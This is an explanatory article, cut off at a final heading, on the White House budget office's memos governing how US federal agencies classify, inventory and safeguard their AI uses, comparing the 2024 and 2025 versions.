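# The White House budget office's memos on how US federal agencies use and buy AI

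## Where the memos came from, whom they bind and who carries them out

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the White House office that directs how US federal agencies run themselves and spend money. Since 2024 it has also set the rules that agencies must follow before they use or buy artificial intelligence (AI). It issues these rules as numbered memoranda to agency heads. OMB issued the first full set under President Biden. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, covered using AI, and M-24-18 covered buying it. In April 2025, under President Trump, OMB replaced them with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which now governs use, and M-25-22, which governs purchases. In December 2025 OMB added M-26-04, on language models.

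The two memos on use have the same basic design. Each agency names a Chief AI Officer (CAIO), most agencies publish a yearly list of their AI uses, and uses that could seriously affect people's rights or safety need safeguards. If an agency cannot apply the safeguards, it must stop the use unless the CAIO grants a waiver.

### What a memo can and cannot do

OMB has a budget arm, a management arm and an arm that reviews legislation. The AI memos come from the management arm, whose head is responsible by law for procurement policy and information policy across the government. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) gives the fullest history of the two memos on agencies' use of AI. Friedler worked in the Biden White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), co-wrote the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights there, and contributed to the 2024 memo.

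One member of the public, commenting on the draft of that memo, doubted that OMB could order an agency to switch off an AI system. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), which answers the comments on the draft, replies that OMB relied on the AI in Government Act of 2020, the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, and its own much older power to set binding policy for how agencies manage information technology.

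OMB has that authority only over the agencies. According to a footnote in both memos, the memo "does not create rights or obligations for the public". Someone harmed by a non-compliant system therefore cannot sue based on the memo alone. They may still invoke the constitutional right to due process, or a statute such as the Administrative Procedure Act, because the safeguards add to existing law without replacing it.

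Enforcement is up to OMB. Some commenters wanted it to make budget approvals depend on compliance. OMB replied that it had several ways of overseeing agencies and saw no need to commit to that penalty in advance.

### The orders and statutes behind the memos

President Trump signed Executive Order 13960 in December 2020, near the end of his first term. It set nine principles for the government's own AI, including that it be lawful, accurate, secure, understandable and regularly monitored. The order required agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses and OMB to write policy to put the principles into effect. No later president has rescinded it. The AI in Government Act, which also became law that December, required OMB to issue a memo on agency use of AI after hearing from the public. Two years later OMB had still not issued the memo.

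Some agencies went ahead anyway. NASA wrote a responsible AI plan in September 2022, and the Treasury wrote a plan for following the order that December. A white paper from two Stanford University centers, the RegLab and the Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), examines how typical they were: *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America’s AI Strategy* (2022). *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) presents the study for an academic audience. The researchers divided the 2020 order, the 2020 act and an earlier Trump order on AI leadership into 45 requirements, then searched the public record in October and November 2022 for evidence that each had been carried out.

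Fewer than 40 percent of the 45 requirements could be verified as carried out, based on a search of public documents from up to 220 agencies. About 88 percent of the agencies that probably had to publish a plan for regulating AI had not done so. Roughly half or more of the agencies had published no inventory of AI uses, including some that demonstrably used machine learning. Agencies may have done some of the unverified work without documenting it publicly, but that limitation hardly applies to the plans and inventories, which they were required to publish.

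Lawrence and colleagues attributed the failures to a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leadership, made worse by vague instructions. They recommended that future mandates specify which agencies must comply, which AI counts, and what it means when an agency publishes nothing. M-24-10 addresses all three points. For the last, it requires an agency with no AI to publish a written statement that it uses none and expects to use none. OMB bases this requirement on the 2020 act.

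In December 2022, Congress passed the Advancing American AI Act, which again required OMB to write a memo and told it to draw on the principles of the 2020 order. The act also wrote into law the inventories that the president had already required.

Much of the memos' substance came from outside OMB. In October 2022, OSTP published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a white paper with no legal force. It set out five protections: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. A technical companion described how to achieve each one. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed OMB to require minimum practices for government AI that affects rights or safety. OMB was to derive these practices, where appropriate, from the Blueprint and from the AI Risk Management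 Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

NIST leaves each organization to decide which risks it cares about and how much risk it will tolerate, whereas the Blueprint names the harms that matter, such as discrimination or loss of access to housing and health care. OMB followed the Blueprint. Friedler and Selbst support this claim by quoting the two documents side by side. The definition of AI that affects rights is nearly the same in both, and so are whole phrases on testing a system in its real-world context. Readers can check these parallels, so the claim does not depend on Friedler's inside knowledge.

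### The 2023 draft and what OMB changed

OMB published its draft on November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, so work on the draft had begun well before the order. The comment period ran to December 5 and brought 208 written submissions. Shalanda Young, then OMB's director, signed the final memo on March 28, 2024.

OMB's draft, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, gave agencies until August 1, 2024 to apply the safeguards or stop using the AI. Many commenters called that too fast, and OMB moved the date to December 1. Others feared that chief AI officers (CAIOs) would have too much freedom to grant waivers. OMB kept the waivers but required CAIOs to recertify them every year and agencies to publish a summary of each with its justification. OMB also added a duty to share custom-written AI code, extended the list of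 sensitive biometric uses, and clarified when people may opt out of an AI-enabled decision.

OMB also relaxed two of the draft's governance rules for large agencies. The final text requires AI to be "a primary role" of the CAIO rather than the primary role, and it requires each agency's AI board to meet twice a year rather than every quarter.

OMB turned down several larger requests. Commenters had asked it to ban certain uses outright, including predictive policing and emotion recognition. OMB answered that agencies should weigh benefits against risks case by case, and may use AI only if its benefits meaningfully outweigh its risks. It rejected a system of risk tiers like the one in the European Union's AI Act, saying its own approach was more streamlined. It also declined to extend the safeguards to state and local governments that run federally funded programs. The memo therefore does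 not cover a state agency that uses AI to administer federal money, even where it would cover a federal agency doing the same work.

### The 2025 revision

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 at the start of his second term, but M-24-10 stayed in force. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, this was because the repeal did not address what agencies had already done under the order. The president also could not end the requirement for such a memo by himself, because it came from two acts of Congress. On January 23, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14179, which gave OMB 60 days to revise both Biden memos in line with a policy of "global AI dominance". OMB issued the replacements on April 3, ten days late.

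Russell Vought, Young's successor as director, signed M-25-21. MeriTalk reported that OMB worked on the revision with OSTP and its director, Michael Kratsios. When the White House announced the memos, Kratsios's deputy, Lynne Parker, said they would remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions. Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed bureaucracy and outdated purchasing for a "widening gap" in the government's adoption of AI, but the announcement included no figures for that gap. His office, which is part of OMB, had led work on the 2024 memo.

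The new text is about a third shorter, down from roughly 14,700 words to 9,700. Outside readers mostly noticed how much remained. In IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use procurement standards*, the analyst Anex-Reis found important omissions but also "more overlap than I expected".

### Who and what the memos cover

Both memos bind executive and military departments and government corporations. They also bind independent regulatory agencies, which the 2020 order had left out. Neither memo binds the Federal Election Commission, the Government Accountability Office, the District of Columbia and territorial governments, or government-owned laboratories run by contractors. Some duties fall only on the CFO Act agencies, the 24 large agencies that must by law have a chief financial officer. Intelligence agencies must appoint a chief AI officer (CAIO) but need not apply the safeguards.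 The Defense Department must apply the safeguards but need not inventory its individual AI uses.

Covered AI means AI that an agency, or someone acting on its behalf, develops, uses or acquires. OMB took its definition of AI from a 2019 defense act and added notes on how to read it. No system is too simple to qualify, so the definition includes logistic regression, a standard statistical formula that the Department of Veterans Affairs uses to estimate patients' health risks. It excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Where AI is one part of a larger computer system, the requirements apply to that part.

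Both memos exclude four activities:

- making rules or policy for AI outside the government
- examining an AI product because its provider is the target of an enforcement or national security action
- developing tests and standards for general use
- basic or applied research, unless its purpose is to build a particular application for the agency

The second exclusion exempts an agency from the memo when it inspects a company's AI tool for violations of law, but not when it then uses the same tool to investigate somebody else.

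Other policies cover some of what the memos leave out. OMB refers agencies to M-21-06, a November 2020 memo, for the regulation of private AI. The most disputed gap is national security systems, which are broadly those that serve intelligence, military command or weapons, or that handle classified information. Commenters in 2023 feared that agencies would apply this label too broadly to exempt AI used in immigration and law enforcement. OMB replied that federal law limits the label and that Biden's order had reserved such systems for a separate national security memorandum. Biden signed that memorandum in October 2024, and his administration issued a risk management framework with it. Trump issued his own memo in June 2026. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) says it calls for closer partnerships with AI companies and orders the protection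 of frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries.

M-24-10 leaves out privacy because OMB set aside problems that arise with any software. Friedler and Selbst add two explanations. The first, which is anecdotal, is that some officials thought the Privacy Act of 1974 was already sufficient, which made new rules hard to justify internally. The second is that a different OMB office from the one that wrote the memo was responsible for privacy. In January 2024 OMB separately asked the public how agencies could improve privacy impact assessments (their reports on systems that handle personal data) in view of AI. The 2025 memo still refers agencies to guidance on those assessments from 2003.

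### Who does the work inside an agency

The CAIO is the central figure under both memos. An agency may give the title to an existing official, such as its chief information officer, as long as that official has significant expertise in AI. Commenters in 2023 wanted these dual appointments to be temporary, but OMB refused because agencies differ so much in size and budget.

The job of the chief AI officer (CAIO) has changed. In 2024 OMB listed 21 responsibilities under the headings of coordinating AI, promoting innovation and managing risk. They included promoting equity and setting up controls to keep non-compliant AI out of use. The 2025 list has ten, and the first is to promote "responsible AI innovation and adoption". OMB now describes the CAIO as someone who will "champion" the agency's AI goals. The CAIO still oversees compliance and decides on waivers, but agency heads must now let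 trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" assess and accept the risks of an AI use. Preferably, these officials are responsible for the program that uses it. This should speed up decisions, but the person who accepts a risk may be the one who most wants the system running, which makes the independent review that the safeguards require more important.

Each CFO Act agency must also have an AI governance board, chaired by the deputy secretary or an equivalent, with the CAIO as vice-chair. Both versions require the board to include officials responsible for privacy and for civil rights. The 2025 text drops the seat for equity and the requirement to meet at least twice a year.

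OMB chairs the CAIO Council, which brings together the CAIOs of the CFO Act agencies, OSTP and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The council develops shared templates and technical resources. In 2024 it was based on Biden's executive order. OMB re-established it in M-25-21 for five years, a term the OMB director can extend.

| | M-24-10 (March 28, 2024) | M-25-21 (April 3, 2025) |
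|---|---|---|
| Name a CAIO | Within 60 days | Within 60 days; agencies may keep the current one |
| CAIO's rank, CFO Act agencies | Senior executive or equivalent | Senior executive or equivalent |
| CAIO's rank, other agencies | At least grade GS-15 | At least grade GS-14 |
| Governance board, CFO Act agencies | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
| Compliance plan | Within 180 days, then every two years until 2036 | Same |
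| Public AI strategy, CFO Act agencies | Within 365 days | Within 180 days |
| Policy on generative AI | Safeguards recommended, no deadline | Within 270 days |

GS-15 is the top grade of the general civil service pay scale, so the change to GS-14 lets a small agency choose someone one grade lower.

Agencies must write two planning documents, a compliance plan and an AI strategy. The compliance plan explains how the agency will meet the memo's requirements. The AI in Government Act requires this plan, so its timetable did not change when OMB replaced the memo, and agencies must write a new one each time the memo is updated. The AI strategy covers the agency's most important current and planned uses of AI, how mature its use of AI is, and what it needs in data, computing and staff. The strategies required by the 2024 memo were due on March 28, 2025, two months after Trump ordered the memo's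 revision and six days before OMB replaced it. OMB set a new deadline of September 30, 2025, and provided a template. Agencies no longer had to explain how they would judge whether an AI use met their equity goals, but they did have to show the public how it would benefit from their spending on AI.

### Why so much survived a change of president

Friedler and Selbst explain the continuity by describing the memos as "intermediate instruments", their term for documents that stand between broad principles and daily practice. An agency head cannot tell from a principle such as "AI should be accurate" whom to appoint or what to test. But OMB could not write a separate rule for each use of AI. Agencies reported more than two thousand uses in 2024, from spotting invasive bullfrogs to assessing veterans' risk of suicide. An intermediate instrument has to be specific enough for agencies to follow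 and OMB to check, and general enough to fit all these uses.

OMB's small technology office can check whether an agency tested a medical model, wrote an assessment and named someone to accept the risk, but it cannot judge whether the model is medically sound. The memos' requirements therefore concern procedure far more than results, and leave questions of substance to the agency's own experts. As a result, an agency can complete every step and still run a poor system.

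Friedler and Selbst argue that any government, whatever its politics, will need something like this if it wants to apply AI principles across many agencies. They also acknowledge more ordinary causes. The statutes and the 2020 order remained in place, and repeating the public comment process would have been a lot of work. Some of the people were also the same. Parker had worked on AI policy at OSTP under Trump, then Biden, then Trump again, and Kratsios had been chief technology officer in the first Trump administration.

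A single change of administration is not enough evidence to separate these causes, and the statutes alone would have guaranteed some kind of memo. The need for an intermediate instrument also does not determine its form. In Canada, officials fill in a questionnaire that produces a risk score, which determines the procedures that apply and how senior an official must approve the system. Systems at the highest risk level need approval from the Treasury Board, OMB's counterpart. The Trump administration could have adopted a similar scheme while keeping its own policy goals, but it edited Biden's text instead.

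The edits changed policy. Friedler and Selbst point to the loss of two individual protections: notice to people harmed by an AI-enabled decision and the choice to opt out of AI. The words "equity" and "bias" are gone, and agencies now have to look only for discrimination that is already unlawful. The effect of other cuts is less clear. In 2024 an agency had to show that AI suited a task better than the alternatives, while in 2025 it has to assess the expected benefit "as compared to existing agency processes". Friedler and Selbst leave open whether this weakens the test or only shortens the wording.

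## Deciding which AI uses need extra safeguards, and listing them publicly

Only a minority of the government's AI uses need the safeguards in OMB's memos. An agency considers four questions to decide whether a particular use does. Is the tool covered AI? Is its output a principal basis for a decision or action? Does that decision significantly affect rights or safety? Is the use on OMB's list of uses presumed to need safeguards unless the agency documents why they do not? The agency publishes its answer in a yearly inventory. Most of the argument has been about the words "principal basis".

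### The definitions

In M-24-10, OMB defined two categories of AI. AI was rights-impacting if its output served as a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or organization that had a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on their civil rights, privacy, equal opportunities, or access to critical government services. It was safety-impacting if its output produced an action, or served as a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. OMB also listed uses it presumed to fall into each category, and some, such as diagnosing patients, were on both lists.

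In M-25-21, OMB merged the two categories into high-impact AI. The output must still be a principal basis for a decision or action, which must have a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on at least one of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
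- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including classified information

The merged definition leaves out harm to the climate or environment and no longer names voting infrastructure. It is broader in one respect, because the decision need not concern a specific person or organization. Software that ranks neighborhoods for police patrols, for example, now fits the definition more easily.

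Neither memo's list of definitions explains "principal basis". The phrase "a principal basis" implies that a decision can have several, so the AI's output need not be the only one. Plainly, an AI-generated score is a principal basis if a lending program rejects every applicant who scores below a cutoff, while AI that only turns handwritten applications into text doesn't provide one. It is harder to say whether a score counts when a loan officer sees it alongside the rest of the file.

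In most consequential government uses of AI, as in that last example, the software informs a person. Friedler told the government technology news site FedScoop, for its article *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, that the principal-basis test confuses some officials and gives others a loophole. She would instead ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test is easier to apply, but it would cover many more tools, including some that only fetch or transcribe documents.

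### The presumed lists

The 2024 memo listed 14 categories of AI use presumed to affect safety and 14 presumed to affect rights. The 2025 memo has a single list of 15. It still covers law enforcement, health care, immigration, critical infrastructure and government benefits, though often with fewer examples, and it narrows or drops other areas.

| Area | On the M-24-10 lists | On the M-25-21 list |
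|---|---|---|
| Law enforcement | Crime forecasting, facial recognition, license plate readers, predicting victims | Crime forecasting, biometric identification, tracking vehicles over time |
| Health care | Diagnosis, treatment, suicide and addiction risk | Diagnosis, treatment, risk assessment |
| Employment | Hiring, pay, dismissal, workplace surveillance | Hiring, pay, dismissal and reassignment in federal jobs |
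| Housing and finance | Tenant screening, mortgages, credit scoring, choosing whom to audit | Federal loans, access to public housing |
| Education | Admissions, detecting cheating, student aid | No entry |
| Elections | Integrity of elections and voting infrastructure | No entry |
| Families | Adoption, child custody, child protection | No entry |
| Emotion and likeness | Detecting emotion or deception, copying a voice without consent | No entry |

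A use dropped from the list can still need the safeguards, because both memos describe their lists as incomplete and the definition still applies. For example, an AI tool that decided who received federal student aid would still affect access to education. But the agency no longer starts by assuming that such a tool needs safeguards, and it doesn't have to record its reasons if it decides the tool doesn't need them.

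OMB also changed what puts a use on the list. Under M-24-10, the presumption applied to any AI that would "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity. Under Section 6 of M-25-21, it applies to AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision in a listed category. Suppose a model ranks benefit claims by how likely they are to be fraudulent, and an investigator decides which to pursue. In 2024 the ranking would almost certainly have counted as a significant influence, so the agency had to treat the model as rights-impacting or make a documented case that it was not. Read literally, the 2025 text lets the agency decide whether the ranking is a principal basis for the decision before it consults the list. The list applies only if the agency decides that it is, and by then the use has already met the most disputed part of the definition, so the presumption adds only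 that the decision is significant.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) describes the change as a move from AI that controls or significantly influences outcomes to AI that is "the principal basis" for them. This description is accurate for the lists but not for the definitions, which use "a principal basis" in both memos.

The 2025 memo is inconsistent on this point. Section 4 says that uses in the listed categories are "automatically presumed to be high-impact" and requires a written record when an official decides that one of them does not meet the definition. Agencies seem to have followed that reading. According to FedScoop, they labeled 110 uses in the 2025 inventory as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings, who analyzed the data, said many agencies explained that the AI was not a principal basis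 for a decision or action. Under a literal reading of Section 6, those uses would never have been presumed high-impact, and the public would have no record of the determination.

### Who can overturn the presumption

In 2024 only the chief AI officer (CAIO) could decide that a presumed use did not meet the definition, and the CAIO could not delegate that decision. The CAIO had to base it on a documented risk assessment of the specific system and its context, and report it to OMB within 30 days with the justification and supporting evidence. The agency had to recertify the decision every year.

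Now "an appropriate agency official" can make the decision by sending the CAIO written documentation. OMB no longer asks for a risk assessment at this step. The CAIO must show the documentation to OMB on request and may reverse the decision at any time. A table of deadlines at the end of the memo also lists direct reporting to OMB, which the main text does not require. Agencies must still publish a summary of each determination and its justification, which gives outsiders some chance to check it. But the official who wants to use the tool may now be the first to judge whether it needs safeguards.

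### A worked case: AI in federal hiring

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sets federal hiring policy. On August 27, 2026, its director, Scott Kupor, told agencies that not using AI may be harming the speed and quality of their hiring. Kupor (2026) concludes in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* that most common uses of AI in hiring are generally not high-impact. Starr, OPM's chief information officer, writes in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* that agencies had been "overly cautious" and often assumed that any AI in hiring was high-impact. Hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80.

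An agency might use AI to find the passages in each résumé relevant to a job's minimum qualifications and summarize them for a human resources official. The tool is covered AI. Pre-employment screening and hiring are on the presumed list, and a rejection clearly affects a person's access to employment. The classification therefore depends on whether the summary is a principal basis for the rejection.

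Kupor argues that an agency usually need not apply the minimum practices to the tool, as long as an authorized official reviews the underlying documents, compares them with the job's requirements and justifies the decision from that record. The official should be able to reach the same result from the source documents themselves. An appropriate official then describes this workflow in writing to the CAIO. OPM supplies model wording for this document.

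This argument has to be consistent with the statement in M-25-21 that a high-impact determination "is possible whether there is or is not human oversight". Kupor repeats the statement and accepts that oversight alone does not exempt a tool. In his account, a tool is exempt because the official's independent review, not the AI output, justifies the decision. If officials merely ratify the AI's output, or if their recorded reasons only restate the AI's reasons, the use is high-impact even though a person signed off. The same is true of AI-generated scores that nobody can trace back to the agency's criteria and the applicant's own answers.

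OPM applies this reasoning to seven groups of tasks, from drafting job announcements to scoring and ranking candidates, and concludes that each is typically not high-impact if the agency meets the conditions. OPM consulted OMB on these views, but they are not official OMB determinations, and each agency is still responsible for making its own. Other hiring laws, such as those on veterans' preference and accommodation for disabled applicants, apply whether or not a use is high-impact.

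Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to the result. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), Anex-Ries says a tool can have a large effect on an outcome and still not be labeled high-impact. Anex-Ries finds the most striking example to be AI that assesses, summarizes and makes recommendations about individual applicants. Labeling such a tool high-impact would require the agency to apply the safeguards but would not prohibit the tool, as Kupor's memo also acknowledges.

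Kupor's reading is defensible on the text, since "principal basis" must exclude something and the memo rules out rubber-stamp review. It is harder to rely on in practice, because the agency classifies the tool once, from a description of its workflow, and is right only if officials review each application independently. M-24-10 defined automation bias, people's tendency to favor automated suggestions too much, but M-25-21 omits the definition. OPM also suggests using sampling and quality checks to establish that résumé-screening outputs are accurate enough "to support the official's reliance" on them. The more officials rely on the outputs, the weaker the claim that their own review justifies the decision. OPM's model wording does commit the agency to reconsider if tests or audits show that the review is not working as described.

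### What the inventories contain

Agencies publish these classifications in their use case inventories. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) told them to list AI uses in development, in pilots and in operation, plus any they had retired since the previous year. The Defense Department and intelligence agencies are exempt. M-24-10 required aggregate figures for uses that agencies did not list individually, including the Defense Department's, but M-25-21 does not.

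Each entry gives the problem the AI is meant to solve, the AI's outputs, any vendor, whether it involves personal data the agency maintains, and which demographic variables the model uses. For deployed high-impact uses, agencies must answer nine more questions about safeguards. They may withhold information only as law and government-wide policy allow, and not to avoid embarrassment.

In 2025 OMB let agencies report 20 common uses of commercial AI on a separate list instead of giving each its own entry. These include transcribing meetings, drafting documents, writing code and unlocking phones with facial recognition. Any of these uses that are high-impact still need their own entries.

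| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual uses reported | 710 | 2,133 | 3,611 |
| Agencies with reported uses | 21 | 41 | 41 |
| Uses classed as needing safeguards | No such label | 351 (16.5%) | 445 (12.3%) |

The 2023 total comes from FedScoop (2024), and the 2024 figures come from OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025). The 2025 figures for agencies and high-impact uses come from Brookings.

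Reported growth rates for AI use cases in 2025 differ because the 2024 total changed. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105 percent from an early count of 1,757. The increase from the final 2024 total was 69 percent. The number of flagged uses also rose as late submissions came in. The *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024) gives 227 as of December 16, 2024, and the number was 351 five weeks later.

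Some of the growth reflects better reporting. NASA reported 425 uses, up from 18, mostly because it began to include research and development. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use had not changed much. Without NASA, the government-wide increase falls to about 51 percent. Brookings found that nearly 60 percent of the 2025 uses with a reported stage were still in development or pilots. Large agencies accounted for 76 percent of all entries.

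The inventories also show little about how heavily agencies use each tool. One entry can describe a small team's experiment or a system that thousands of people use. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said more than three quarters of CFO Act agencies had each given at least 10,000 employees a major AI chatbot in 2025. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, examined 11 selected agencies in its audit *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). Their reported AI uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. The generative AI uses among them rose from 32 to 282, or from about 6 percent of the total to 25 percent.

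### How agencies differ

Agencies classify very different shares of their AI as needing safeguards. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* compares several large inventories from 2025. The table lists FedScoop's percentages alongside OMB's 2024 data.

| Agency | Uses, 2024 | Needing safeguards, 2024 | High-impact share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 229 | 145 (63%) | 59% |
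| Justice | 240 | 124 (52%) | 36% |
| Homeland Security (DHS) | 183 | 34 (19%) | 23% |
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | 271 | 4 (1.5%) | Under 1% |
| NASA | 18 | 0 | Under 1% |

Differences in mission explain part of this. NASA, for example, said most of its AI was still in research. Mission explains less at HHS, which runs health and welfare programs but classed only two of its nearly 450 uses as high-impact. It listed another 13 as presumed to be high-impact but determined not to be.

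One of the 13 is a Palantir system at the office that cares for unaccompanied migrant children. It extracts information about parents from the notices that border officials send when they separate a family. HHS called the system safety-impacting in 2024, but decided in 2025 that it only pulled data points from documents and was not a principal basis for any decision. FedScoop also found a planned generative AI tool that would make "the first cut at scoring" essays for health-service scholarships. HHS had flagged it in 2024, but in 2025 listed it neither as high-impact nor as presumed high-impact. The published explanations are too short for an outsider to tell whether HHS misclassified any of these uses, and the department did not answer FedScoop's questions.

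DHS used similar reasoning for ELITE, another Palantir tool, saying it was not high-impact because it produced only standardized address data. Varoon Mathur, a former AI adviser at OMB, told FedScoop the classification was "jarring to see". DHS revised its inventory in July 2026, months after the April deadline for applying the safeguards to high-impact uses. Law enforcement was the department's most common use of AI in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

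Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name. Of those flagged in 2024, 175 kept the label after the memo changed and 32 lost it. The 32 included nine Justice Department uses for law enforcement, and agencies cited the principal-basis test for more than half of the 32. Eight other uses gained the label. The comparison covers only uses that kept the same name, so it may miss tools that agencies renamed or redesigned.

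Agencies publish little information even about uses labeled high-impact. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses in 2025 lacked some required information about safeguards. Friedler noticed that Veterans Affairs had published more detail about its precautions in 2024. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* criticizes the descriptions for typically being one sentence long and says few citizens would ever come across them.

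Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers technology that assists officials' judgment as well as technology that replaces it, and a questionnaire score places each system at one of four impact levels. A tool that only informs a decision can therefore receive moderate safeguards, whereas under OMB's memos it needs either all of the minimum practices or none. Canada still depends on officials to answer the questionnaire honestly. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard calls for public bodies to publish a structured record for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with people directly. This threshold is close to the one OMB used for its presumed lists in 2024. The UK records cover fewer kinds of AI than the American inventories, which also include back-office tools, but they devote more space to how a tool works and how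 staff use its output.

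## Applying the safeguards, waiving them or stopping the AI

An agency must apply seven minimum practices to any AI use it classes as high-impact, or stop using the AI. M-25-21 gave agencies 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that they had applied these practices, and several large departments had published nothing by then. The earlier memo, M-24-10, set a deadline of December 1, 2024 for a longer list of practices, and most of the AI that needed safeguards was not ready by that date.

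### The seven practices

For each high-impact use, M-25-21 requires an agency to do the following:

1. Test the AI before deploying it. The agency prepares tests and a plan for reducing risks, based on the results it expects in real use. If it cannot see the code, model or data, it can query the system and study the outputs, or have the vendor run the agency's test data.
2. Write an impact assessment. This covers the AI's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and when the agency will reassess it. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it.
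3. Monitor the AI in use. The agency looks for security problems, declining performance and possible violations of privacy or civil rights law. This includes periodic human review where feasible.
4. Train the people who operate the AI to interpret its output and act on it. The training must be specific to the system.
5. Provide human oversight suited to the use and, when practicable, a fail-safe that limits harm. A safety mechanism that has to act instantly does not need a person's approval each time.
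6. Give people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. An agency can adapt an appeals process it already has.
7. Let end users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate, and use it in decisions about the AI.

The independent reviewer has a narrower job than before. In 2024 OMB told the reviewing office to ensure that the system worked as intended and that its expected benefits outweighed its risks. Now the reviewer identifies concerns and gaps. The official accepting the risk must receive those comments, but the memo doesn't require that official to resolve them.

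M-24-10 also contained several requirements that OMB later cut or loosened. Those marked "R" below applied only to rights-impacting AI.

| Subject | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between groups | Test performance across demographic groups and mitigate harmful disparities (R) | Assess effects on civil rights and plan for harms such as unlawful discrimination |
| Notice to people harmed by a decision | Required (R) | Not required |
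| Opting out in favor of a human | Required where practicable, with exceptions (R) | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Human review of AI in use | At least yearly, and after significant changes | Periodic, where feasible |
| Benefits against risks | Do not use AI whose benefits do not meaningfully outweigh its risks | Document expected benefits and potential impacts |
| Consultation | Affected communities and the public (R) | Feedback option for end users and the public |

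OMB used "should" in its 2024 rule on benefits and risks, making the rule weaker than the requirements around it. The rule still gave officials grounds to reject a system that worked as designed but did more harm than good. M-25-21 tells agencies to stop using AI if they cannot properly mitigate its risks, but does not ask them to weigh those risks against the benefits.

### An invented example: flagging fraudulent benefit claims

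Suppose an agency has a model that flags benefit claims as probably fraudulent. The agency suspends payment on every flagged claim until an investigator examines it, so the flag is a principal basis for the suspension. Fraud detection is also on the 2025 list of presumed high-impact uses. The agency tests the model on 20,400 old claims whose outcomes it knows, half from each of two racial groups.

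| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claims | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest claims flagged (false alarms) | 200 (2%) | 600 (6%) |
| Fraudulent claims | 200 | 200 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 150 (75%) | 150 (75%) |
| Share of all flags that are wrong | 57% | 80% |

Overall, the model classifies 95.6 percent of claims correctly and wrongly flags 4 percent of honest claims. But an honest claimant in group B is three times as likely as one in group A to have a payment suspended.

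Under M-24-10, the agency must compare the model's performance across the groups, so it finds the gap. It should also check whether the model uses another attribute as a stand-in for race. Suppose frequent changes of address explain much of the gap, and removing this variable lowers group B's false-alarm rate to 3 percent, which spares 300 honest claimants. The agency must make this or another correction if the gap leads to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, or makes the government's treatment of people less equitable. If it cannot adequately reduce a risk of unlawful discrimination, it must stop using the model for decisions. It must also consider whether catching 300 fraudulent claims justifies suspending payments to hundreds of honest people.

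If the agency deployed the original model and live claims followed the same pattern, it would have to notify 1,100 people, 800 of them honest. In each notice, it would explain how to contact the agency and, where a right of appeal exists, how to appeal. The agency could delay a notice during an active investigation. It would not have to let anyone opt out, because OMB exempted AI used solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud.

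Under M-25-21, the agency must still test the model, assess its effects on civil rights and plan how to mitigate the harms it anticipates. If the data include race, the assessment must describe that information. But the agency need not calculate a false-alarm rate for each group, and it could report only the combined rate of 4 percent. The civil rights assessment would probably reveal the gap if the agency did it carefully. The agency must give the 1,100 people access to human review and an appeal, when appropriate, but the memo does not require it to tell them that AI flagged their claims. They may learn from other correspondence that their payments have stopped but not know that there is a model to challenge.

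### Did the 2025 cuts weaken protection against discrimination?

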